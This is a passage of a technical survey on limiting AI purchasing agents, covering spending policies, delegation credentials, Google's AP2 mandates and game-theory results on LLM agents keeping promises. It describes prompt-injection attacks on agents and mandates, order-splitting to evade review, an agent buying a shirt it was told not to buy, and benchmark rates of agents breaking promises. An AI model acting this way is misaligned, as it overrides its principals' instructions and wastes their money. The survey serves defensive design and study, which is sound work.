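If a system like FORGE intercepts every relevant action and its record of events is accurate, it can guarantee that no action its policy forbids takes place. The guarantee covers the policy as written, which may differ from what its author wanted. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) similarly uses "authorized" to mean only that an action complies with the rules in force, which may be bad or incomplete.

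A policy that allows any payment up to $10,000 will allow a $9,500 payment to a fraudulent seller. Progent cannot stop an attack that makes an agent prefer one permitted product to another, because buying either one is within the rules. Ciliberto and colleagues object that whoever writes a policy must foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. They propose that the agent prove each call safe instead.

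Translating ordinary language into formal rules can also introduce errors. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate written policies into Datalog, but the model may leave out a condition or invent one. They therefore check that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a basis in the original text. Neither check can detect a requirement that is missing from the original text.

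Strict rules can block the task that the company wants done. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES's policy prevents. In the server purchase, the bank account number comes from the seller, an untrusted source, so a rule that accepts account numbers only from trusted sources would block payment to any new seller. The company would need someone to confirm the number by another route, such as a phone call.

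Asking a person is a common solution to such conflicts, but people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading them, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. A company can limit the number of requests by asking only about large payments and new recipients, though it accepts more risk from small payments to known sellers.

Steps that the policy allows individually can also cause harm in combination. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a company that lets a person draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment. A rule applied to each step separately would allow both. Likewise, an agent could avoid a manager's review of payments above $2,000 by splitting a $9,500 order into five parts. If the company runs two purchasing agents and tracks their spending separately, each can stay within a $10,000 limit while together they spend $20,000.

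FORGE can express rules about such combinations because its graph includes earlier events and can cover several agents. Someone still has to think of each combination and write a rule for it. This is harder for a general assistant than for an agent with a single job, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of tools.

### Giving the agent fewer tools

Reid and colleagues describe an alternative to elaborate policies for agents that deal with strangers. A company can give the agent a narrow task and so few tools that no combination of them could do serious harm. The agent follows a standard procedure and passes on its results in a fixed format that ordinary software can check. Before using the agent, the company has testers take the model's place and try to break out of the restrictions.

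This approach suits repetitive work that needs some flexibility, such as answering customers' questions or extracting data from insurance claims. Reid and colleagues mention an agent at the hardware chain Bunnings that helps customers choose products from a catalogue.

A narrow version of the purchasing agent could search for servers, ask for quotes and fill in a draft order, but would have no payment tool. An employee would check the order and pay. A successful prompt injection could produce a bad draft or reveal information the agent had access to, but it could not make the agent spend money. The company would need few rules and could test most of what the agent can do.

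But the agent does less of the work this way. It could not accept an offer that expires overnight, or deal with a seller whose ordering process does not fit the form. For a single $10,000 purchase, this protection is worth a few minutes of an employee's time. A company that makes hundreds of small purchases a day has more to gain from letting the agent pay, and can limit the damage from a mistake by setting a low limit on total spending.

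## Credentials and payment mandates that carry limits to other parties

The spending limit in the company's payment program protects the company, but the seller and the bank that has to make the payment cannot see it. When the agent places an order for $9,500, neither knows whether the company allowed the agent to spend that much, or to buy anything at all. Both need a statement of the agent's authority that they can check for themselves.

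### Why lending a password or a card fails

The simplest way to let an agent buy something is to give it a company card number or an employee's password for the seller's website. The seller's system then cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. The agent can do everything the employee can, such as change the delivery address, even though the company only wanted it to buy four servers. In a dispute, the seller's records show only the employee's account. If a prompt injection makes the agent reveal the password, the company has to change it for everyone who uses it.

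A *delegation credential* states what one agent may do. The table lists what the credential must contain, with invented entries for the server purchase.

| What the credential states | Entry for the server purchase |
|---|---|
| Who delegates | The company, through an employee who may approve purchases |
| To which agent | The agent that holds the private key matching public key *pk* |
| For what | Four servers, for no more than $10,000 in total |
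| Until when | Friday at 6 p.m. |
| Whether the agent may pass it on | Yes, to one other agent, for no more than $2,000 |

The credential identifies the agent by a public key because anyone can copy a name. The seller can check the agent's identity by asking it to sign a nonce. The vendor's name would not identify the agent, since the vendor may run thousands of agents for different customers.

### Access tokens and standing permission

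Many websites let other programs act for their users through OAuth, an industry standard. If the seller's website supports it, an employee logs in and sees which permissions the agent is asking for, such as reading prices and placing orders. Once the employee approves, the website gives the agent an *access token*, a string of characters that the agent presents with every request. The seller's system checks which permissions the token carries and whether it has expired. The agent never receives the employee's password, and the company can cancel the token without affecting anyone else.

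These permissions are often broad and can last much longer than a single task. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. It may have a valid purchasing token that the user approved weeks earlier, so the shop accepts the order. Only the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the shop cannot see that record.

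The Fortune article proposes turning each request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce. In the shirt example, the agent might be allowed to search for 15 minutes but not to buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The user approves these limits before the agent starts, and the provider signs a record linking the user's account, the agent and the task. A 2023 extension to OAuth lets a token specify details such as an amount and a payee, so OAuth can carry some of this information. But the limits help only if the shop's system interprets and checks them.

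The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. The bill would not expressly require evidence linking the records of the agent's provider, the shop and the payment service.

### Tokens that can only be narrowed

The company's agent may delegate part of the order, such as buying network cards for up to $2,000, to a specialised agent. If it shares its own token, the second agent can spend the full $10,000. The first agent could request a token with a lower limit from the issuer, but this takes time and requires the issuer to be online. *Macaroons*, a type of token that Google researchers described in 2014, let any holder add a restriction without contacting the issuer, and nobody who receives the restricted token can remove the restriction.

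Macaroons use a *keyed hash*, written HMAC(*K*, *text*), which nobody can compute without the secret key *K*. They use each hash as the key for the next one.

1. The company's payment program has a secret key *K*. It computes *T*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "purchase 417") and keeps the result to itself.
2. It adds the company's limit by computing *T*₁ = HMAC(*T*₀, "at most $10,000"). The agent receives both texts and *T*₁.
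3. The agent adds a lower limit by computing *T*₂ = HMAC(*T*₁, "at most $2,000"). The second agent receives all three texts and *T*₂, but not *T*₁.
4. When the second agent requests a payment of $1,800, the payment program starts from *K* and recomputes the hashes from the texts. If the last one equals *T*₂, it checks the payment against every restriction.

Suppose *T*₁ is 5d0b and *T*₂ is c83e (both values are invented and shortened). The table shows what happens if the second agent tries to get more than $2,000.

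| What the second agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| It deletes "at most $2,000" and presents c83e | The program computes 5d0b and refuses |
| It changes "$2,000" to "$9,000" and presents c83e | The program computes an unrelated hash and refuses |
| It tries to calculate 5d0b from c83e | It fails, because nobody can reverse the hash |
| It adds a new line, "at most $10,000" | The token is valid, but the $2,000 limit still applies |

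The hashes protect the wording of the limits, but the payment program still has to keep running totals. One total must cover all of purchase 417, because the first agent could give six other agents a $2,000 token each, which together would authorise $12,000. The program can keep this total because every token derived from the original contains the purchase number.

Anyone who has the key that checks a macaroon can also forge one, so a company can let its own payment program check macaroons, but not an outside seller. Digital signatures solve this problem by using separate keys for signing and checking. The company signs the first set of limits along with the agent's public key, and the agent signs any narrower limits with its private key. Anyone who has the company's public key can check the whole chain of signatures, but can't add to it without one of the private keys.

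### Stolen tokens, revocation and long chains

An ordinary access token works for whoever has it, so a thief who copies one from a log can use it until it expires. If a credential contains the agent's public key, the thief also needs the matching private key, which the company can keep out of the model's reach, like its bank key. The program that holds the private key still has to check each order against the limits before signing it.

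Revoking a macaroon is easy when one program checks every token. If the company's payment program adds purchase 417 to a list of cancelled purchases, all the tokens derived from it stop working immediately. To stop only the second agent, the company needs to give that agent's restriction its own number.

Revoking a credential is harder when outsiders check it. A seller that verifies a signed credential on its own computer will not know that the company cancelled it ten minutes ago. The seller could check with the company before accepting each order, but then it could not accept orders while the company's server was down. Alternatively, the company could issue credentials that expire quickly. A thief could use a one-hour credential for at most an hour, but a three-day negotiation would need dozens of renewals. Neither approach can undo an order that the seller has already accepted.

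When one agent delegates to another, it must also not pass on more authority than it has. If *S*ₖ is the set of actions that the agent at step *k* may take, then every step must satisfy *S*ₖ ⊆ *S*ₖ₋₁. This is simple to check for amounts of money but harder for descriptions. For example, a program may be unable to decide whether a network card counts as "server equipment", in which case the safe response is to refuse. A longer chain also involves more organisations whose keys someone could steal. Instructions that nobody wrote as formal limits, such as a preference for sellers with a local repair service, can be lost as well. A company can reduce these risks by stating in the original credential how many times agents may pass it on.

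### Proving authority without revealing the limits

A credential that lists an agent's limits also reveals them to whoever checks it. A seller who knew that the agent could spend $10,000 would have little reason to accept $9,500. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) presents a prototype that uses a zero-knowledge proof to keep such details private.

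The agent publishes an identifier, a hash of its plan, a nonce *n* and a time *t*. It keeps its secret key, the plan and its private attributes, such as a spending limit, to itself. The proof is meant to establish that

- the agent knows the secret behind the identifier,
- its plan matches the published hash, and
- the plan and the private attributes satisfy a policy built into the proof system.

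A gateway accepts the request if the proof is valid, nobody has used *n* before, and *t* falls within the permitted period. Because the proof covers *n* and *t*, an attacker cannot attach a new nonce to an old proof.

Creating a proof took an average of 352 milliseconds on a desktop processor, and checking it took 309. Both times include starting the software, so the cryptography takes less time than that. The proof is 805 bytes long. These figures are for a very small policy whose proof has only 531 equations. Computing a SHA-256 hash inside such a proof normally takes more than 20,000 equations, so the prototype presumably hashes the plan outside it. If so, the proof is tied to a particular hash but does not show that the plan with that hash is the one that satisfied the policy.

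Changing the policy requires rebuilding the proof system and repeating its *trusted setup*, a procedure that generates the system's public values from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also acknowledge that nobody has independently audited the prototype, and that they did not test it on chains of agents.

Their main conclusion applies to simpler credentials too. They distinguish evidence of an agent's identity, evidence that a request is authorised, and evidence of what a system executed. In the server purchase, a signature can show that an order came from the company's agent, and a proof can show that an order for four servers at $9,500 complies with the company's policy. The payment program could still carry out a different order afterwards. To detect this, the seller would also need a receipt or a report from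 a TEE.

### One purchase through the Agent Payments Protocol

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give sellers and payment companies evidence of what a user has authorised. In April 2026 it released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away. Google also donated the protocol that month to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. A *mandate* is a signed, machine-readable statement of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or do. The first version of AP2 had separate mandates for the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has only two. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and by what means.

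Each mandate can set limits for a future purchase (*open*) or authorise one specific order (*closed*). Suppose an employee wants the agent to buy the servers overnight.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One allows four servers of either of two models, from any of three sellers. The other allows a payment of up to $10,000 to one of those sellers. Both contain the agent's public key and an expiry time.
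2. A *trusted surface*, which is a screen controlled by ordinary software without a language model, shows the drafts to the employee. The employee approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
3. During the night, the agent agrees to buy four servers for $9,500. The seller signs a checkout document with the items, price and terms.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this order. Both contain the hash of the seller's checkout document, so nobody can use them for a different order.
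5. A *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token for this order.
6. The seller compares the checkout mandates with its current offer and the employee's limits, then passes the token to its payment processor.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order, takes the payment and signs a receipt. The seller signs another receipt for the order.

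| Document | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The trusted surface, after the employee approves | The seller |
| Open Payment Mandate | The trusted surface, after the employee approves | The credential provider, the payment processor and, if involved, the card network |
| Checkout document | The seller | The seller, by comparing its hash with the one in the mandate |
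| Closed Checkout Mandate | The agent | The seller |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The agent | The credential provider, the payment processor and, if involved, the card network |
| Checkout Receipt | The seller | Whoever examines a dispute |
| Payment Receipt | The payment processor | Whoever examines a dispute |

If the employee is present, the trusted surface shows the finished order and signs the closed mandates directly once the employee approves it. A seller that cannot tell whether an order complies with an open mandate can also require this approval by returning an error that brings the employee back to decide.

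The closed Checkout Mandate also prevents the buyer or seller from later producing different terms. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a companion standard for catalogues and shopping carts, requires the mandate to include the seller's complete signed checkout, so the buyer's signature covers the seller's.

The agent can show each party only the entries in the mandate that the party needs. To allow this, the trusted surface signs hashes of the individual entries, each combined with a random number so that nobody can guess the hidden text. A seller would see its own name on the list of approved sellers but not the names of its two competitors. The $10,000 limit is in the Payment Mandate, which is meant for the payment companies. But the payment token can carry that mandate through the seller's system, so the company should make sure it is encrypted.

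AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a budget for repeated purchases. The budget works like the running total in the company's own payment program, but it covers the payments under one mandate. AP2 also says that anyone checking a mandate must reject it if it contains a type of limit they do not recognise. Otherwise, an old payment system could ignore a new limit and approve the purchase.

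How far a seller can trust an approval depends on who controls the trusted surface and its signing key. An outside organisation, such as the employee's bank, can issue a credential to certify that the surface asked for the employee's approval. Alternatively, the agent's vendor can provide the surface and sign with its own key. This is simpler, but the seller then has only the vendor's word that anyone at the company approved the purchase. It also gives more power to a vendor that may earn commissions on what its agents buy.

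### What the card networks are building

AP2 needs the support of the companies that process payments, and they have schemes of their own. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, focuses on identity. An agent signs its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can tell a recognised agent from a malicious bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a substitute card number that works only for that agent. Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google to record what the user authorised. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 standardises how to define and communicate a user's consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify that consent as evidence.

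American Express offers developers a kit called Agentic Commerce Experiences. The company describes itself as a closed-loop network, meaning that it generally issues its own cards and deals with shops directly. Visa and Mastercard payments usually involve separate banks for the cardholder and the shop, so American Express is better placed to compare a user's permission with the shop's order.

The FIDO Alliance (2026) is trying to turn some of this work into common standards. A working group led by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI covers how users delegate authority and how services recognise agents. Another, led by Mastercard and Visa, is developing payment specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. American Express supports the effort. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's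 *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), it would let the companies in a payment see what the consumer had authorised, information they do not routinely share today. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports a further effort to connect the existing schemes.

There are many projects, but much less evidence of actual use. Mastercard's Australian service is already available, and PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes plans to reach more users. The $5 trillion figure in the FIDO Alliance announcement is an estimate of what agents might buy worldwide by 2030, not a count of purchases. AP2's sample programs use simulated payment companies, so no money moves. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) examined the protocol in August 2026, when no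 complete public deployment was available to test.

Most of the examples also involve consumers. In AP2's documentation, agents buy shoes and concert tickets, and the user can name the product and usually the shop in advance. The server purchase fits less well because the employee may not know the seller's name when signing the open mandates. The company could omit the list of approved sellers, but then the agent could pay anyone. It would be safer for the agent to search first and the employee to approve the finished order.

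### Attacks on the mandates

Security researchers have concentrated on what happens before anyone signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tests prompt injection on the first version of AP2 and points out that mandates protect a transaction's execution but not the reasoning that leads to it. A malicious product description could make the agent choose an overpriced server, and every signature on the resulting order would still be valid. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) proposes a way to bind the decision as well.

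Version 0.2 fixed some of the earlier problems but not this one. Aviv identified eight high-risk threats in that version, built a test system covering the protocol's five possible architectures, and demonstrated all eight, along with countermeasures. The mandates still do not protect the messages between agents or the results of tool calls. Since the tests used a purpose-built system, they show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed against a commercial service.

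AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, and it treats every language model as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore relies on the mandate's limits to reduce the damage a compromised agent can do. This works well when the limits are narrow. If the employee approved two server models from three known sellers, an injection can achieve little more than a poor choice among them. But if the mandate allows any equipment for up to $10,000, the company could lose the whole amount.

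An injection could also change the limits themselves, because the agent drafts the mandate that the employee approves. For example, it might cause the agent to add a fourth seller to the list. The trusted surface would display the addition accurately, but an employee who approves many mandates a day might not notice it.

The designers' argument also assumes that the agent can use a mandate only once. An open mandate remains valid until it expires, so a compromised agent could use it to order $9,500 worth of servers from each of two approved sellers. Both orders would be within the limit, and neither seller would know about the other's order. AP2 forbids the agent to present another order unless it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. It also recommends that ordinary software, not the language model, control the signing key. The payment companies may refuse overlapping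 orders, but the specification doesn't require them to. The company should choose a credential provider that refuses them, since it would see both orders.

Other weaknesses are in the software. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in AP2's sample code, which is not a payment service but is often copied by developers. In one, a seller's server responded to a program that had not identified itself. The researchers confirmed this on a running system and found the others by analysing the code. The paper traces three of the vulnerabilities to the specification, including a failure to enforce limits on who receives the money. This last criticism seems too strong for the current specification, which requires the credential provider to check any list of approved payees in the mandate, although including a list is optional.

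The documentation is ambiguous about units, which could cause expensive mistakes even without an attacker. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50, which looks like dollars. A longer example elsewhere uses 20000 for a limit of $200. If one program wrote the company's $10,000 limit as 1,000,000 cents and another read that number as dollars, the agent could spend $1 million.

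### When the record is complete but the purchase is wrong

The headline of the Fortune article makes a broader objection, that AP2 can track a purchase exactly but is "no help" when the agent buys something the user did not approve. AP2 prevents such purchases only where sellers require a mandate for every agent order. A shop with that rule would reject the order for the shirt, because the user never signed a mandate for it. If the shop also accepts old access tokens or saved cards, the agent can still buy the shirt.

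The objection is more serious when the agent stays within a mandate that was too broad. The record would show that the employee approved the limits and the order complied with them, which would help the seller more than the company. AP2's designers reply that the signed documents help a card network decide who is accountable, because it can compare what the user approved with what the user disputes. But the specification leaves the dispute procedure to others, and signatures cannot settle the legal question of who bears the loss. AP2 itself also doesn't provide for refunds or returns, so a company that wants to be able to send back unsuitable servers has to make sure that the seller's signed terms allow it.

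### The signatures underneath

All the signed credentials are secure only if nobody can forge the signatures. AP2's examples use ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve method. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate an ECDSA private key from the public key and then sign mandates in the company's name. The zero-knowledge prototype has a similar weakness, while the keyed hashes in macaroons are much less exposed. A mandate that expires after an hour only has to withstand attacks available during that hour. Receipts may be needed as evidence years later, when a forger could produce equally convincing ones, so the parties should record hashes of the receipts in a public log while the signatures are still secure. Signatures designed to resist quantum computers already exist, but they are larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA, a US standard, takes 2,420 bytes per signature, compared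 with 64 for ECDSA. The seven signed documents in the server purchase would need about 17 kilobytes of signatures instead of 448 bytes, which is still negligible for a $10,000 order. Coordinating the change is harder, because the company, the seller, the credential provider and the payment processor must all support the new method before any of them can stop accepting the old one.

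## Why agents need binding promises, and what experiments show

A signed mandate can show the seller that the company's agent is allowed to spend $9,500. It doesn't make the seller ship the servers after taking the money, or make the company pay for servers it has already received.

### The hold-up problem

Suppose the servers are worth $11,000 to the company and cost the seller $8,000. At a price of $9,500, each side gains $1,500. The table shows what happens if one side performs first and the other then breaks its promise.

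| What happens | Company's result | Seller's result |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their promises | +$1,500 | +$1,500 |
| The company pays and the seller keeps the servers | −$9,500 | +$9,500 |
| The seller ships and the company doesn't pay | +$11,000 | −$8,000 |
| Neither side goes first | $0 | $0 |

The party that performs second gains more by cheating than by keeping its promise. If both sides expect this, neither goes first, and they lose a deal worth a combined $3,000 to them. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. A party that has to bear its costs first may refuse to start because the other party can exploit it afterwards.

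The company can also exploit the seller without cheating outright, by renegotiating the price once the work is done. Suppose it agrees to pay $9,500 for servers built to its specification. They cost the seller $8,000 to build, and nobody else would pay more than $6,000 for them. Once they are finished, the company can offer only $6,500. The seller does better to accept than to sell them elsewhere, but it loses $1,500 on the job. A seller who foresees this won't build the servers.

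*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who pays a contractor for a house that will take more than a year to build. Contractors often finish such jobs because they want more business or a good reputation. An AI agent may have no lasting reputation to lose, since its operator can shut it down and start another at any time. Wyse and colleagues therefore warn that an agent's promise may be only *cheap talk*, the game theory term for statements that a speaker can make or go back on without penalty.

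### How a penalty changes the prisoner's dilemma

If both sides have to act at the same moment, neither can wait to see what the other does. The purchase is then a *prisoner's dilemma*, the standard example of two self-interested parties both ending up worse off than they could have been. The table uses the points from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares ways of getting AI agents to cooperate. The company's points come first.

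| | Seller ships | Seller keeps the servers |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Company doesn't pay** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who keeps a promise (cooperates) loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. If the seller ships, the company gets 3 points by not paying and 2 by paying. If the seller keeps the servers, the company gets 1 point by not paying and 0 by paying. The company therefore does better by breaking its promise (defecting) whatever the seller does, and the same holds for the seller. So both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have had 2 each if both had cooperated.

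Now suppose they first sign a contract under which a player who defects alone pays *t* points to the one who cooperated. If the seller ships, the company gets 2 points by paying and 3 − *t* by not paying. If the seller keeps the servers, the company gets *t* points by paying and 1 by not paying. In both cases, paying is better when *t* is more than 1. With a penalty of 1.5 points, the game looks like this.

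| | Seller ships | Seller keeps the servers |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pays** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Company doesn't pay** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

The penalty makes keeping the promise the better choice for each side, whatever the other does. The contract adds no points to the game and forbids no moves, and if it works, nobody pays the penalty. But someone must be able to collect it, which requires escrow, a deposit or a court.

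Several weaker arrangements do not resolve the dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues point out that defecting remains the better choice if the players only talk beforehand, if one of them commits to a move and announces it, or if an outsider recommends a move to each. They also cite a 2005 result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie, who showed that payments promised without the other player's agreement do not produce cooperation in this game. Later proposals therefore often require every player to accept the contract before it takes effect.

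### Programs that read each other

A player can also build the promise into the agent itself. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's source code as input and then either cooperates or does not. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

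The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and get 2 points each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the first player gets at most 1 point, so neither player has a reason to switch. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to a 1984 paper.

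Exact matching is fragile. If the company's developer calls a variable "price" and the seller's developer calls it "cost", their programs defect against each other even if they otherwise behave identically. The same happens if only one side updates its program. The players would have to agree on every character of the code in advance, which strangers are unlikely to do.

FairBot, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), bases its choice on what the other program does rather than how its developer wrote it. It cooperates if it can prove mathematically that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs proof of what the other will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. In simplified form,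 the argument runs as follows.

1. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there is a proof of *P*, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true. The statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" is therefore itself provable.
3. Löb's theorem says that whenever this kind of statement is provable, *P* is provable too. In symbols, □(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*, where □ means "it is provable that".
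4. A proof of *P* therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. DupocBot, a later version, considers only proofs up to a length *k* and defects unless one shows that the other program will cooperate, so nobody can exploit it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, report that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if *k* is large enough. They also wrote a computer-checked version of the theory in Lean and settled an open question about how DupocBot fares against a related program.

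Simulation is easier to implement than proof. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that simulates its opponent and responds to what the opponent would do. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε. If ε is 5%, the chain of simulations stops after 20 programs on average. The method works poorly with three or more players, because each program then has to simulate several others, and new simulations can start faster than existing ones finish.

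None of these methods applies directly to an agent whose decisions come from a language model. Lin and colleagues point out that another agent can learn almost nothing about a neural network's behaviour from its millions of weights. In their system, each agent therefore acts through a readable program, and a language model reads the other agent's program and writes a suitable response. They report that this worked in several simple coordination games and a foraging game on a grid. However, the language model's interpretation of a program is only an informed guess, and a misleading comment in the code might fool the model.

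For the server purchase, mutual inspection has two further drawbacks. The company would have to show the seller its agent's negotiating strategy, perhaps including the highest price it would pay. The seller would also need evidence, such as an attestation report, that the program it read is the one the company runs. Both problems are smaller if the parties inspect only a short program that holds the money and keep their agents private.

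### Four mechanisms compared

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models respond to such incentives. They had six models play four games and told them to maximise their own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

- In the *prisoner's dilemma*, they played for the points given above.
- In the *public goods game*, three players decide whether to contribute to a common pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally.
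- In the *trust game*, one player decides how much money to entrust to another, who quadruples it and then decides whether to share it.
- In the *traveler's dilemma*, two sellers choose a price from $2 to $5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense.

They played each game without any mechanism and then with each of four.

- Under *repetition*, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they can see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
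- Under *reputation*, players change partners every round and see a new partner's record. A fuller version also includes the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Under *mediation*, players may let a mediator with published rules choose for them. For instance, the mediator could cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, but defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone.
- Under *contracts*, players attach payments to actions, as in the 1.5-point penalty. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs it.

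The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on which proposal to use. Every combination of models played three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. The table shows their average points as a share of the possible gain, where 0% is the result if everyone defects and 100% is the result if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Traveler's dilemma | Average |
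|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 9% | 6% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 36% | 10% | 43% | 2% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 67% | 4% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 89% | 36% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 81% | 67% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 78% | 71% | 80% |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts had the best average, but in the prisoner's dilemma they were barely ahead of mediation and repetition. Their advantage was largest in the public goods game, which has three players.

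Of the four games, the trust game is the most like paying an unknown seller in advance, and in it repeated dealings worked better than contracts. But the company may never deal with the seller again, so it would have to rely on the seller's reputation or on a contract. Reputation did worse than contracts in all four games.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population whose users gradually switch to the models that score best. Without a mechanism, the share of the gain fell to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 99%, because the models that failed to cooperate lost users. The method did not work for reputation, the weakest mechanism, so it remains unclear whether reputation would improve in the same way.

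The averages also don't show how the points were divided. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of what full cooperation would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A company whose agent negotiates badly could therefore sign a contract that makes the deal possible but gives the seller most of the benefit.

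### Why theory does not predict the differences

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, mediation and contracts can each support it as an equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can do the same if another round is likely enough.

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players cooperate until one of them defects, and both defect from then on. If another round follows with probability δ, a player who always cooperates expects a total of 2/(1 − δ) points. A player who defects at once gets 3 points in that round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 50% or more. CoopEval sets δ to 80%, so the expected total is 10 points for cooperating and 7 for defecting.

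The proof shows that cooperation is possible, but the theory doesn't determine whether players will reach it. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium under every mechanism, because a player who expects everyone else to defect and refuse any contract can do no better than defect too.

The results probably differ because of how much each player has to assume about the others. Once both sides have signed the contract with the 1.5-point penalty, the company doesn't need to predict the seller's choice, because paying is better whatever the seller does. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts the models proposed made cooperating at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did. The group also needed only one good proposal, as long as the others recognised it and signed. Mediation also required players to decide correctly whether to delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often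 failed to do so even when it would have benefited them.

Reputation is much more demanding because players have to believe that future partners will read their record and punish them for defecting. They also have to distinguish a partner who cheated from one who defected to punish a cheater. The models mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their explanations under reputation. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Cooperation also fell when the models had more information or a higher chance of further rounds, although in theory both should increase it.

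CoopEval's results come from games with fixed payoffs, in which software enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost. Each combination of models played only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single match, and the models are no longer the strongest available. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the type of mechanism matters than they are about how often a current agent would keep a promise.

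### How often agents break their promises

In CoopEval, players sign a contract and then choose an action. In a real deal, the parties often have to act in several steps and can't foresee everything they will need. Wyse and colleagues studied this situation in CT-Bench, a board game for two agents.

The players, Red and Blue, start in the same corner of a board of 16 squares and try to reach the opposite corner. Each move uses up one chip in the colour of the square. Most squares are red or blue, but Red has no blue chips and Blue has no red ones. A player who reaches the opposite corner gets 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. Wyse and colleagues told the agents to be selfish and had them play on three types of board.

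| Board type | Number of boards | Who needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | Neither player |
| Mutually dependent | 20 | Both players, who each need two chips from the other |
| Asymmetric | 40 | Only Blue |

In the main version, players promise to pay for some of each other's later moves instead of handing over chips in advance, and nothing forces them to keep these promises. Six models, mostly playing against copies of themselves, broke an average of 32% of their promises. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-4.1 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

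Some boards reproduce the hold-up problem. If both squares next to the goal are red, Blue needs Red's help at the end, when Red may no longer need anything from Blue. Players in Red's position broke 30% of their promises at that point.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game, in one of three forms.

- A *programmatic contract* lists the squares that each player will pay for. Software transfers the chips automatically, and a player who has run out of promised chips loses all its points.
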